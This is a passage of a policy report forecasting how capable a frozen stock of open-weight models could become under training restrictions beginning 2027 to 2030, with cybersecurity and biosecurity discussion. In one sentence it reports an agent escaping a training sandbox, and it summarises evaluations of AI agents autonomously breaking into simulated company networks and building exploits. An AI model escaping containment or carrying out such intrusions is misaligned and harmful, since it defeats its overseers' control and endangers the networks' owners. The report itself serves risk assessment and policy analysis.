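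Agents that repair software could matter most for old equipment. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, Schneier, Adkins and Evron imagine organisations using agents to repair other companies' software without waiting for the maker. This could protect machines whose makers have abandoned them, but it also raises the question of who pays when such a repair breaks something. Schneier, Adkins and Evron call the whole scenario speculation.

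### Targets that change slowly

The obsolescence view is strongest where defenders can change the target quickly:

| Target | How quickly defenders can change it | What else can stop the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Software that updates itself | Days or weeks | Sandboxes and other layers of protection |
| Neglected computers and devices | Only when the owner replaces or disconnects them | Monitoring of the network around them |
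| People, as targets of fraud | Habits change over years | Checks on payments |
| The human body | Hardly at all, apart from vaccines | Scarce skills, equipment and materials |

A stronger model can fail to help defenders against fraud. Open models have been able to write convincing fraudulent emails for years. A newer model can filter email, but it doesn't make people less trusting on the phone. Pilz and colleagues point out that protecting people from manipulation by AI may require software that reads their private messages, which many would find worse than the fraud. Defenders have better options after the victim has been convinced. A bank can delay an unusual transfer or call the customer back, and this works equally well whichever model wrote the message.

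In biology, a better model may not give defenders much of an advantage. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Even a very good one might not find a cure for a poison that someone designed with a slightly worse one. The gap between the models may be small as well. They expect a leader's advantage to shrink wherever performance approaches a maximum, and GLM-5.2 already answers graduate-level science questions about as well as the best closed models do. (Exam questions test only part of what an attacker would need to know.)

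If the target doesn't change, the growth view's concern about absolute danger becomes decisive. As before, *E*(*t*) is what the stock can do and *D*(*t*) is the difficulty of harming the target. Suppose *E* is 90 at the start of a freeze and rises by 5 a year as harnesses and tools improve. If *D* starts at 100 and rises by 10 a year, the target stays out of reach and its safety margin grows every year. If *D* stays at 100, the target comes within reach after two years, and no later improvement in software security will put it out of reach again. For targets that don't change, a regime has to keep the stock well below the threshold from the beginning.

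The usual reply is that someone with a plan must still obtain materials and do difficult work by hand, which a frozen model can't do for them. If *a* is the chance that a would-be attacker gets a sound plan and *b* is the chance that they can then carry it out, their chance of success is *a* × *b*. If a model raises *a* from 10% to 90% while *b* stays at 1%, the chance of success rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, which is nine times as high but still low. Any measure that halves *b* also halves the chance of success.

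Governments can reduce *b* without touching the model. Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop an attacker even if the necessary knowledge were freely available. Toner adds measures that would limit the harm from a successful attack, including stockpiles of protective equipment, better outbreak monitoring, and vaccines and drugs that work against many diseases. Nuclear controls are a partial precedent. They were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get (Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*).

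This reply is a good reason to doubt that open weights alone would soon let an untrained person cause a pandemic. It is a weaker reason to ignore the stock, because *b* can change too. A model that helps with each failed step may teach some of the missing skill, and laboratories that accept orders from software could supply more of it. If *b* rose from 1% to 10%, the same advice would give a 9% chance of success. A low chance per person also adds up when many people try, and one success could do enormous harm.

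### What a freeze does to defence

Pilz et al. and Toner both assume that the best models will keep improving. Toner mentions using GPT-6-level defences against GPT-5-level attacks, but only as one part of a wider effort to adapt. A ban only on releases would not rule this out, because closed developers would keep training.

A ban on all training of more capable models would freeze the capability gap between the open stock and the best closed model, except for gains either side made from better harnesses and more computing power. The size of the gap would depend on when training stopped. If it had stopped in May 2026, defenders would have had Mythos Preview, while the best open models would have been DeepSeek V4-Pro and its contemporaries. If it had stopped in September, attackers would also have had GLM-5.3.

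Mozilla's figures give an idea of how much a halt in training would slow defenders. If training had stopped before Mythos Preview, Mozilla would have had to keep using models such as Opus 4.6, which it was using when it fixed 60 to 70 bugs a month. At that rate, it would have needed six or seven months to fix as many bugs as it did in April. That delay is serious when open models are four months behind and still improving. It matters less when nobody is training stronger models for attackers to use, because defenders would have years to do the same work.

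They would also keep several advantages over the users of old open models:

- *The closed models themselves.* Their developers could continue to serve them and to improve the harnesses around them. But they would have to keep them running, and companies normally retire old models when new ones replace them. A regime might need to require continued access for hospitals, utilities and the maintainers of important software.
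- *More computing.* Pilz and colleagues note that large developers can run many more copies than an attacker can, even when their models are no better. By the calculation above, this matters a great deal for finding flaws.
- *Private information.* Defenders have the source code, the plan of the network and a record of what normally happens on it. An attacker has to discover all of this, often noisily.
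- *Ordinary security work.* Installing repairs, removing old accounts, disconnecting unsupported devices and redesigning weak components need no new model. The NCSC's advice on 1 December, after two models had solved the hardest simulated attack that AISI has built, was to put fewer systems on the internet and install repairs within hours (KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026)).

Regulators could also allow developers to train narrow defensive tools. This is simplest for systems that would be hard to use in an attack, such as those that recognise fraudulent payments, unusual network traffic or the first signs of an outbreak. The tools that helped Mozilla most are the hardest to exempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found flaws for Mozilla to repair, but it also built 948 working exploits that give an intruder greater control of a Linux machine. An exemption for models that find flaws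 would therefore cover some of the most dangerous models, and regulators would have to ensure that their weights stayed secret and limit who could use them.

Defenders would be in most trouble if honest developers obeyed the training ban and others did not. Pilz and colleagues warn that a pause works only while few people can train dangerous models, and that cheaper chips and better methods gradually increase that number. Defenders whose own models had stopped improving would then face models trained in secret, or old ones trained further on a few rented chips. The longer the ban lasted, the more safety would depend on finding such projects, and on having used the first years to fix the weaknesses that old models could already exploit.

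## A forecast of the ceiling for restrictions that begin between 2027 and 2030

Under mid-range assumptions, a frozen stock of open models could do about as much after three years as the best closed model could do on the day the restriction began. Five years of better harnesses, new tools and cheaper computing would improve the stock by about as much as closed developers progress in seven months. Delaying the restriction by a year would add about twelve months of that progress. The forecast is rough, and its weakest part is the assumptions about computing.

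### Four start dates

In the base case, all training of more capable agent models stops, including further training of old weights, and so does the release of new models. The halt could begin on 1 March 2027, 1 January 2028, 1 January 2029 or 1 March 2030.

The first date is three months away, which is too soon for a treaty. Restrictions by then would take emergency decisions by a few governments and companies, above all in China, where the developers of the strongest open models are based. A company can act that quickly. For example, OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a training sandbox (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

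In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also call for industry-wide limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Progress would be measured by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested this measure a week earlier, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. If the first limit were well above today's closed models, the open stock could keep growing until open models reached that limit.

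A start at the end of 2027 fits the British government's timetable. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
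- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these limits training or the publication of weights, although the fourth could lead to such a limit. The compact could start a freeze only if governments added such a limit and put it into force within the year, which looks unlikely. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight schedule.

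By the end of 2028, governments might have had time to turn a general compact into a binding agreement between the United States and China. The research institute MIRI has drafted one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. People could keep using existing models, subject to the separate limit on further training of old weights. MIRI estimates that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and that someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if both countries paused without worldwide enforcement. MIRI concedes that the political will doesn't exist yet.

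A wave of serious attacks could create it. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*, November 2026). *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) describes the expected threat as AI malware, including ransomware, by 2028.

A start in early 2030 would probably mean that earlier attempts had failed, or that governments had agreed only after a disaster. By then, a treaty would have to be stricter to have the same effect. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) warns that better algorithms and hardware keep lowering the amount of computing needed for a dangerous model, which is why its draft treaty restricts research as well as training runs. The thresholds would need revising anyway, since an earlier version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, calls its numbers best guesses.

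Announcing any of these dates in advance could enlarge the stock, because developers of open models would have a reason to release unpublished models before the deadline, possibly with less safety testing than usual.

### The method

The forecast measures everything in *months of frontier progress*, where one month is the amount by which the best closed models typically improve in a month. If *s* is the start date, *L* the lag of open models behind closed ones, and *G*(*k*) the gains on fixed weights after *k* years, then

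ceiling = *s* − *L* + *G*(*k*)

The forecast gives the ceiling as a date. A ceiling of "June 2027" means that the frozen stock, with the best harness, tools and budget then available, can do what the best closed model could do when developers tested it in June 2027. If the date is after the restriction starts, it refers to the model that closed developers would have had by that date if they had continued at their current pace.

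The gains level off because a harness can only repair failures that don't come from missing skill, and because extra attempts help less and less. The forecast assumes that half of the remaining gain arrives every 18 months:

*G*(*k*) = *G*<sub>max</sub> × (1 − 2<sup>−*k*/1.5</sup>)

Under this formula, 37% of the total arrives within one year, 75% within three and 90% within five.

All inputs in the table below are this report's estimates, in months of frontier progress. "Low" and "high" refer to the resulting ceiling, so the longest lag is in the low column.

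| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag when the restriction starts (*L*) | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Better harnesses and new tools | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| More inference compute for the same money | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Loss from outdated knowledge | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| **Total later gains (*G*<sub>max</sub>)** | **3** | **8** | **20** |

The central case uses a lag of six months, close to the lag evaluators find in hacking, and the high case uses Epoch AI's average of four months across all subjects. The low case is based on the 8-point gap on Epoch AI's index. Closed developers took eight and a half months to gain that many points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

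Converting a harness gain into months requires two more assumptions, also this report's estimates. The first is that the length of task the best closed models can manage doubles every five months. This is between the 5.7 months that Lyptus Research found for hacking and the 4.2 months that the nonprofit METR found for software work, as cited in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The second is that doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. If a better harness raises a model's success rate from 40% to 50%, the odds rise from 0.67 to 1, a factor of 1.5. That is equivalent to log<sub>2</sub>(1.5) = 0.58 doublings of task length, or about three months. The central estimate of four months adds a little for new tools and for long jobs, where small repairs compound.

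Cheaper computing and extra attempts share a row because the savings from the first pay for the second. If the price of a run falls from $400 to $80, an attacker can buy five runs for $400 or one for $80, but not five for $80. The forecast assumes that users keep their budgets constant and spend all the savings on more attempts or longer runs.

In AISI's tests, 20 times as many tokens let a closed model reliably complete tasks six times as long. That is 2.6 doublings of task length, or about two doublings for each tenfold increase in tokens. At five months per doubling, a tenfold increase would be worth ten months. But AISI started from a tight limit, and later increases should bring less, so the central case halves this to five months. If running the same model becomes about 5.5 times cheaper in three years, the gain is

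5 × log<sub>10</sub>(5.5) ≈ 3.7 months

which is three quarters of the five months in the table. The low case assumes a threefold fall in cost at the same rate of return. The high case assumes a tenfold fall and AISI's full measured effect.

The deduction for outdated knowledge is the least realistic part of the formula, because it levels off while the actual loss keeps growing. The five-year values are therefore probably too high for work on recently changed software.

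### The results

Rounded to whole months, the later gains are:

| Case | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (3 × 0.37, 0.75, 0.90) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Central (8 × 0.37, 0.75, 0.90) | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| High (20 × 0.37, 0.75, 0.90) | 7 | 15 | 18 |

If a restriction starts on 1 January 2028, the best open model in the central case is six months behind the closed frontier, at the level of July 2027. Three years of gains add six months, which raises the ceiling to the closed frontier of January 2028. In the low case, the lag is nine months and the gains add two, so the ceiling is June 2027. In the high case, the lag is four months and the gains add fifteen, so the ceiling is December 2028.

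The next table gives the central ceiling for every start date, with the low and high values in brackets:

| Restriction starts | At the start | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Sep 2026 (Jun 2026 to Nov 2026) | Dec 2026 (Jul 2026 to Jun 2027) | Mar 2027 (Aug 2026 to Feb 2028) | Apr 2027 (Sep 2026 to May 2028) |
| 1 January 2028 | Jul 2027 (Apr 2027 to Sep 2027) | Oct 2027 (May 2027 to Apr 2028) | Jan 2028 (Jun 2027 to Dec 2028) | Feb 2028 (Jul 2027 to Mar 2029) |
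| 1 January 2029 | Jul 2028 (Apr 2028 to Sep 2028) | Oct 2028 (May 2028 to Apr 2029) | Jan 2029 (Jun 2028 to Dec 2029) | Feb 2029 (Jul 2028 to Mar 2030) |
| 1 March 2030 | Sep 2029 (Jun 2029 to Nov 2029) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2029 to Jun 2030) | Mar 2030 (Aug 2029 to Feb 2031) | Apr 2030 (Sep 2029 to May 2031) |

In the central case, the gains cancel out the lag after three years, and the stock barely improves after that. The high values are much further from the central ones than the low values are, because cheap computing might help far more than expected, whereas the gains can't fall much below zero.

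The low and high values are unlikely because every input would have to be wrong in the same direction to reach them. But the ranges depend on closed models continuing to improve at their recent pace and open developers continuing to follow them. They don't cover a breakthrough or a decision by Chinese companies to stop publishing their best models.

### What the stock could do

AISI's hardest test shows what some AI agents could already do before 2027, the first start date. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in, so the agent has to find its own. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time.

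GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

GPT-6 Astra was out by September 2026, so the closed frontier passed this marker between July and September. In the central case, the best open model on 1 March 2027 would match the closed frontier of those months. It would have roughly an even chance of being able to solve Zero Energy on the day the restriction began, and a better chance a year later. In the low case, the stock would need five years to reach the marker. For the three later start dates, the stock would be past the marker from the first day, even in the low case.

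The NCSC comes to a similar conclusion without a formula. Its warning of 1 December 2026, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, followed the Zero Energy results. KBY Technologies reports that the agency took its estimate of a four-to-six-month lag from AISI's work and expects open models to reach comparable capability during 2027. The agency also considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet its basic standards. It adds that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier are probably out of date.

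Solving Zero Energy doesn't mean a model could break into any well-defended company. The test network had nobody watching it or responding to alarms, was smaller than most company networks, and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration mistake also gave the agents more internal access at the start than AISI intended. However, AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling".

The forecast may also overstate how easily a frozen model could get past a marker like this one after the restriction starts. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had never seen models do in its networks. If an older open model completely lacks that skill, a better harness and more attempts may not supply it, even if they are worth several months of progress on ordinary benchmarks. A newer open model trained before the restriction would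 already have the skill in its weights. For the hardest tasks, months of progress gained after training are therefore less useful than months gained from training.

The frontier has moved quickly since AISI tested models on its two earlier networks. AISI reports that in spring 2026, a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", the 20-hour attack in which GLM-5.2 stalled, in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. About half a year later, two models solved a much better protected network in every attempt.

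For the later dates no such test exists yet, so the only available translation is the length of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed tasks of 3.2 expert hours half the time. If that length doubles every five months, the frontier *m* months after February 2026 manages

3.2 × 2<sup>*m*/5</sup> hours

This gives the following central values for the stock three years after each start date:

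| Restriction starts | Ceiling after 3 years | Months since February 2026 | Length of task solved half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | March 2027 | 13 | 19 hours (half a working week) |
| 1 January 2028 | January 2028 | 23 | 78 hours (two working weeks) |
| 1 January 2029 | January 2029 | 35 | 410 hours (ten working weeks) |
| 1 March 2030 | March 2030 | 49 | 2,850 hours (about 16 months of work) |

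For the first date, the low and high cases are 7 and 89 hours. The last two rows extend the trend far beyond any task that anyone has timed, so they are best read as "months of expert work" rather than exact figures. The trend may also start too low, since it implies about four hours for April 2026, when Mythos Preview was already completing a 20-hour attack. According to Help Net Security, AISI's researchers have warned that without a token limit, success rates would be too high to estimate such task lengths reliably.

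Long jobs become possible at different times. A stock of models that can do ten weeks of programming would be able to develop and maintain attack software, but it would still need a cooperative laboratory to run experiments and a person to judge the work where success is hard to recognise.

### An earlier attempt and a check against 2025

Eli and Joel made an earlier forecast of this kind with support from SaferAI, an organisation that works on measuring AI risks. They extended the survey by Davidson and colleagues to estimate how fast improvements made after training accumulate, using the survey's unit, the compute-equivalent gain. They argued that any risk assessment of a published or stolen model should allow for these improvements.

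Eli and Joel called their results "very rough estimates" and concluded that the available data were insufficient. They wanted experiments on how well different improvements combine, and direct tests of dangerous capabilities instead of averages over many tasks. Their forecast also included fine-tuning, which a frozen stock rules out.

The forecast depends heavily on how improvements combine. Suppose each year's new techniques are worth as much as tripling the training compute. If the gains multiply, five years bring a factor of 243. If each year's techniques mostly fix the same failures as the last year's, the total may never get far beyond 3. The 2026 studies of harnesses are closer to the second case, so this forecast has a maximum, but most of those studies cover only months.

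Scores from 2025 allow a partial check of the method. If a restriction had begun on 31 December 2025, the central lag of six months would have put the open stock at the closed frontier of June 2025. OpenAI's o3, one of the best closed models at that time, scores 147.3 on Epoch AI's index, and DeepSeek-V3.2, a leading open model released that December, scores 146.5. The difference is well within the margin of error. The method does worse for a restriction starting on 31 August 2025. The forecast would have put the open stock level with closed models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, which scores 142.0. Alibaba had already released a version of Qwen3-235B that scores 145.8, so the stock would have been almost four points stronger than forecast.

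The later gains are harder to check. A 2026 harness by Luo and colleagues raised the success rate of Qwen3-8B, an open model released in spring 2025, from 58.0% to 65.5%. This gain equals 2.3 months by the conversion above, but the baseline had almost no harness, so part of the gain was already available when the model came out. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 successive versions of a harness with another open model from 2025 and found no clear improvement. The forecast assumes a harness gain of 1.5 months after one year, between these two results.

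Neither study covers the third or fifth year. A government could test this now by running the best open models of 2023 and 2024 on AISI's tasks with today's harnesses and budgets. It would have to allow for these models gaining less from long runs than newer ones do.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table takes the central ceiling three years after a start on 1 January 2028 and changes one input at a time:

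| Input changed | Effect of the low value (months) | Effect of the high value (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Start date, one year earlier or later | −12 | +12 |
| More inference compute | −1.5 | +6 |
| Lag | −3 | +2 |
| Harnesses and tools | −1.5 | +2.3 |
| Time for half the remaining gain to arrive (3 years or 6 months) | −2 | +1.9 |
| Outdated knowledge | −0.8 | +0.8 |

The start date matters more than any of the uncertain inputs. In the central case, delaying restrictions by a year adds 12 months to the ceiling, while later gains total 7 months after five years. In the low case, a year's delay adds four times as much as the later gains. Later gains exceed the effect of a year's delay only towards the high end, where they reach 18 months. *G*<sub>max</sub> would have to be about 13 months instead of 8 for five years of gains to equal a year's delay.

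This comparison depends on how fast closed models improve, which the table doesn't show because it is in months of frontier progress. Measured in doublings of task length, the central estimate of the gain after five years is about 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4. At the current pace of one doubling every five months, a year's delay adds 12 ÷ 5 = 2.4 doublings. It would add 4.8 if progress sped up to a doubling every two and a half months. If progress slowed to its average pace since 2019, a doubling every 9.8 months, the delay would add only 1.2, slightly less than the 1.4 from later gains. So the growth view is strongest if frontier progress is about to slow down, and the case for an early start is much stronger if progress accelerates.

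The pace also has the largest effect on any estimate of what the stock could do by a later date. If restrictions begin on 1 January 2029, the central ceiling three years later is 410 hours of expert work, assuming a doubling time of five months. It is about 1,030 hours at METR's 4.2 months, 226 hours at Lyptus Research's 5.7 months, and 38 hours at the slower average pace since 2019. All the assumptions about harnesses and computing together produce a far narrower range.

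Delaying a restriction by a year raises the ceiling by less than 12 months of progress if open developers stop keeping up with closed ones. A delay can raise it much more than usual when a capability that only closed models have is about to spread, as in early 2027. A restriction on 1 March would come just as open models approached the level needed for Zero Energy, while one in September would almost certainly be too late to keep that ability out of the stock.

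### If modest post-training continues

A restriction may stop large training runs but fail to stop small ones on old weights. The best available example of what further training can do is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai made from the same base model as GLM-5.2. The improvement in odds between the two can be converted into months in the same way as a harness gain:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Worth in months |
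|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 4.6% | 28.3% | 15 |
| ExploitGym, 2 hours | 29 of 869 | 105 of 869 | 10 |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 9 |
| DeepSWE | 46.2% | 66.9% | 6 |
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 54.7% | 62.5% | 2 |

The average is about eight months, which is probably too high for work in general because the largest gains are in areas close to what Z.ai had the model practise. Evaluations that combine several tests suggest a smaller step. AISI found GLM-5.2 level with closed models from February 2026 on short hacking tasks, and Epoch AI's estimate of a six- to seven-month lag in October puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from March or April.

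This report's central estimate is that continued small-scale training would add up to 12 months, on top of the 8 from harnesses, tools and computing. That equals one and a half rounds at the average of the table, or several smaller ones. With the same levelling off, the total gain would be:

| Case | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully frozen weights | 3 | 6 | 7 |
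| Modest post-training continues | 7 | 15 | 18 |

Letting this training continue for five years would raise the ceiling by about 11 months, almost as much as starting the whole restriction a year later. After three years, a stock from 1 January 2028 would reach the frontier level of October 2028 instead of the level of January 2028. Post-training can also add skills that a harness can't, so these extra months would probably matter more on the hardest tasks.

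The draft treaty would allow some of this, since its limit on modifying old models permits fairly large training runs. It would also permit new models trained with fewer than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, if the authorities approved them. DeepSeek-R1, an open model from 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. MIRI expects better algorithms to make models trained just below the limit more capable than models trained at that scale today, potentially by a lot. Without the planned restrictions on research, new small models might eventually overtake the frozen stock.

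### If chips are restricted as well

The draft treaty would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would track new chips and look for existing ones through purchase records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers.

For a user outside the monitored facilities, this would remove most of the gain from cheaper computing. This report's estimate for that row drops from 5 months to 1, and the remaining month comes from better software on the same hardware. *G*<sub>max</sub> falls to 4 + 1 − 1 = 4 months, and the gains after one, three and five years fall to about 1, 3 and 4 months. The ceiling after three years is only three months lower than in the base case.

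The effect is small because one attacker can do a lot with 16 chips. An H100 running DeepSeek R1 can process about 2 million tokens an hour. If GLM-5.2 ran as fast, 16 H100s would process 32 million tokens an hour and complete a 100-million-token attack run about every three hours. That is roughly 2,800 runs a year, more than enough to attack a single target repeatedly.

The limit would hinder attacks on many targets much more. One run against each of 100,000 companies would take those chips about 36 years. The limit could also stop private use of the largest models. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, and Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about 1,400 GB at 4 bits per parameter, not counting memory for its working notes. GLM-5.2 needs only about 377 GB and would fit easily. Monitored facilities could still run the larger models for honest customers and watch for misuse.

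Small-scale training would also remain possible. A run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations takes about a week on 16 H100s, so one of 10<sup>23</sup> would take about ten weeks. A patient group could therefore still improve an old model under a chip limit at this level, though training a new frontier model in secret would be much harder.
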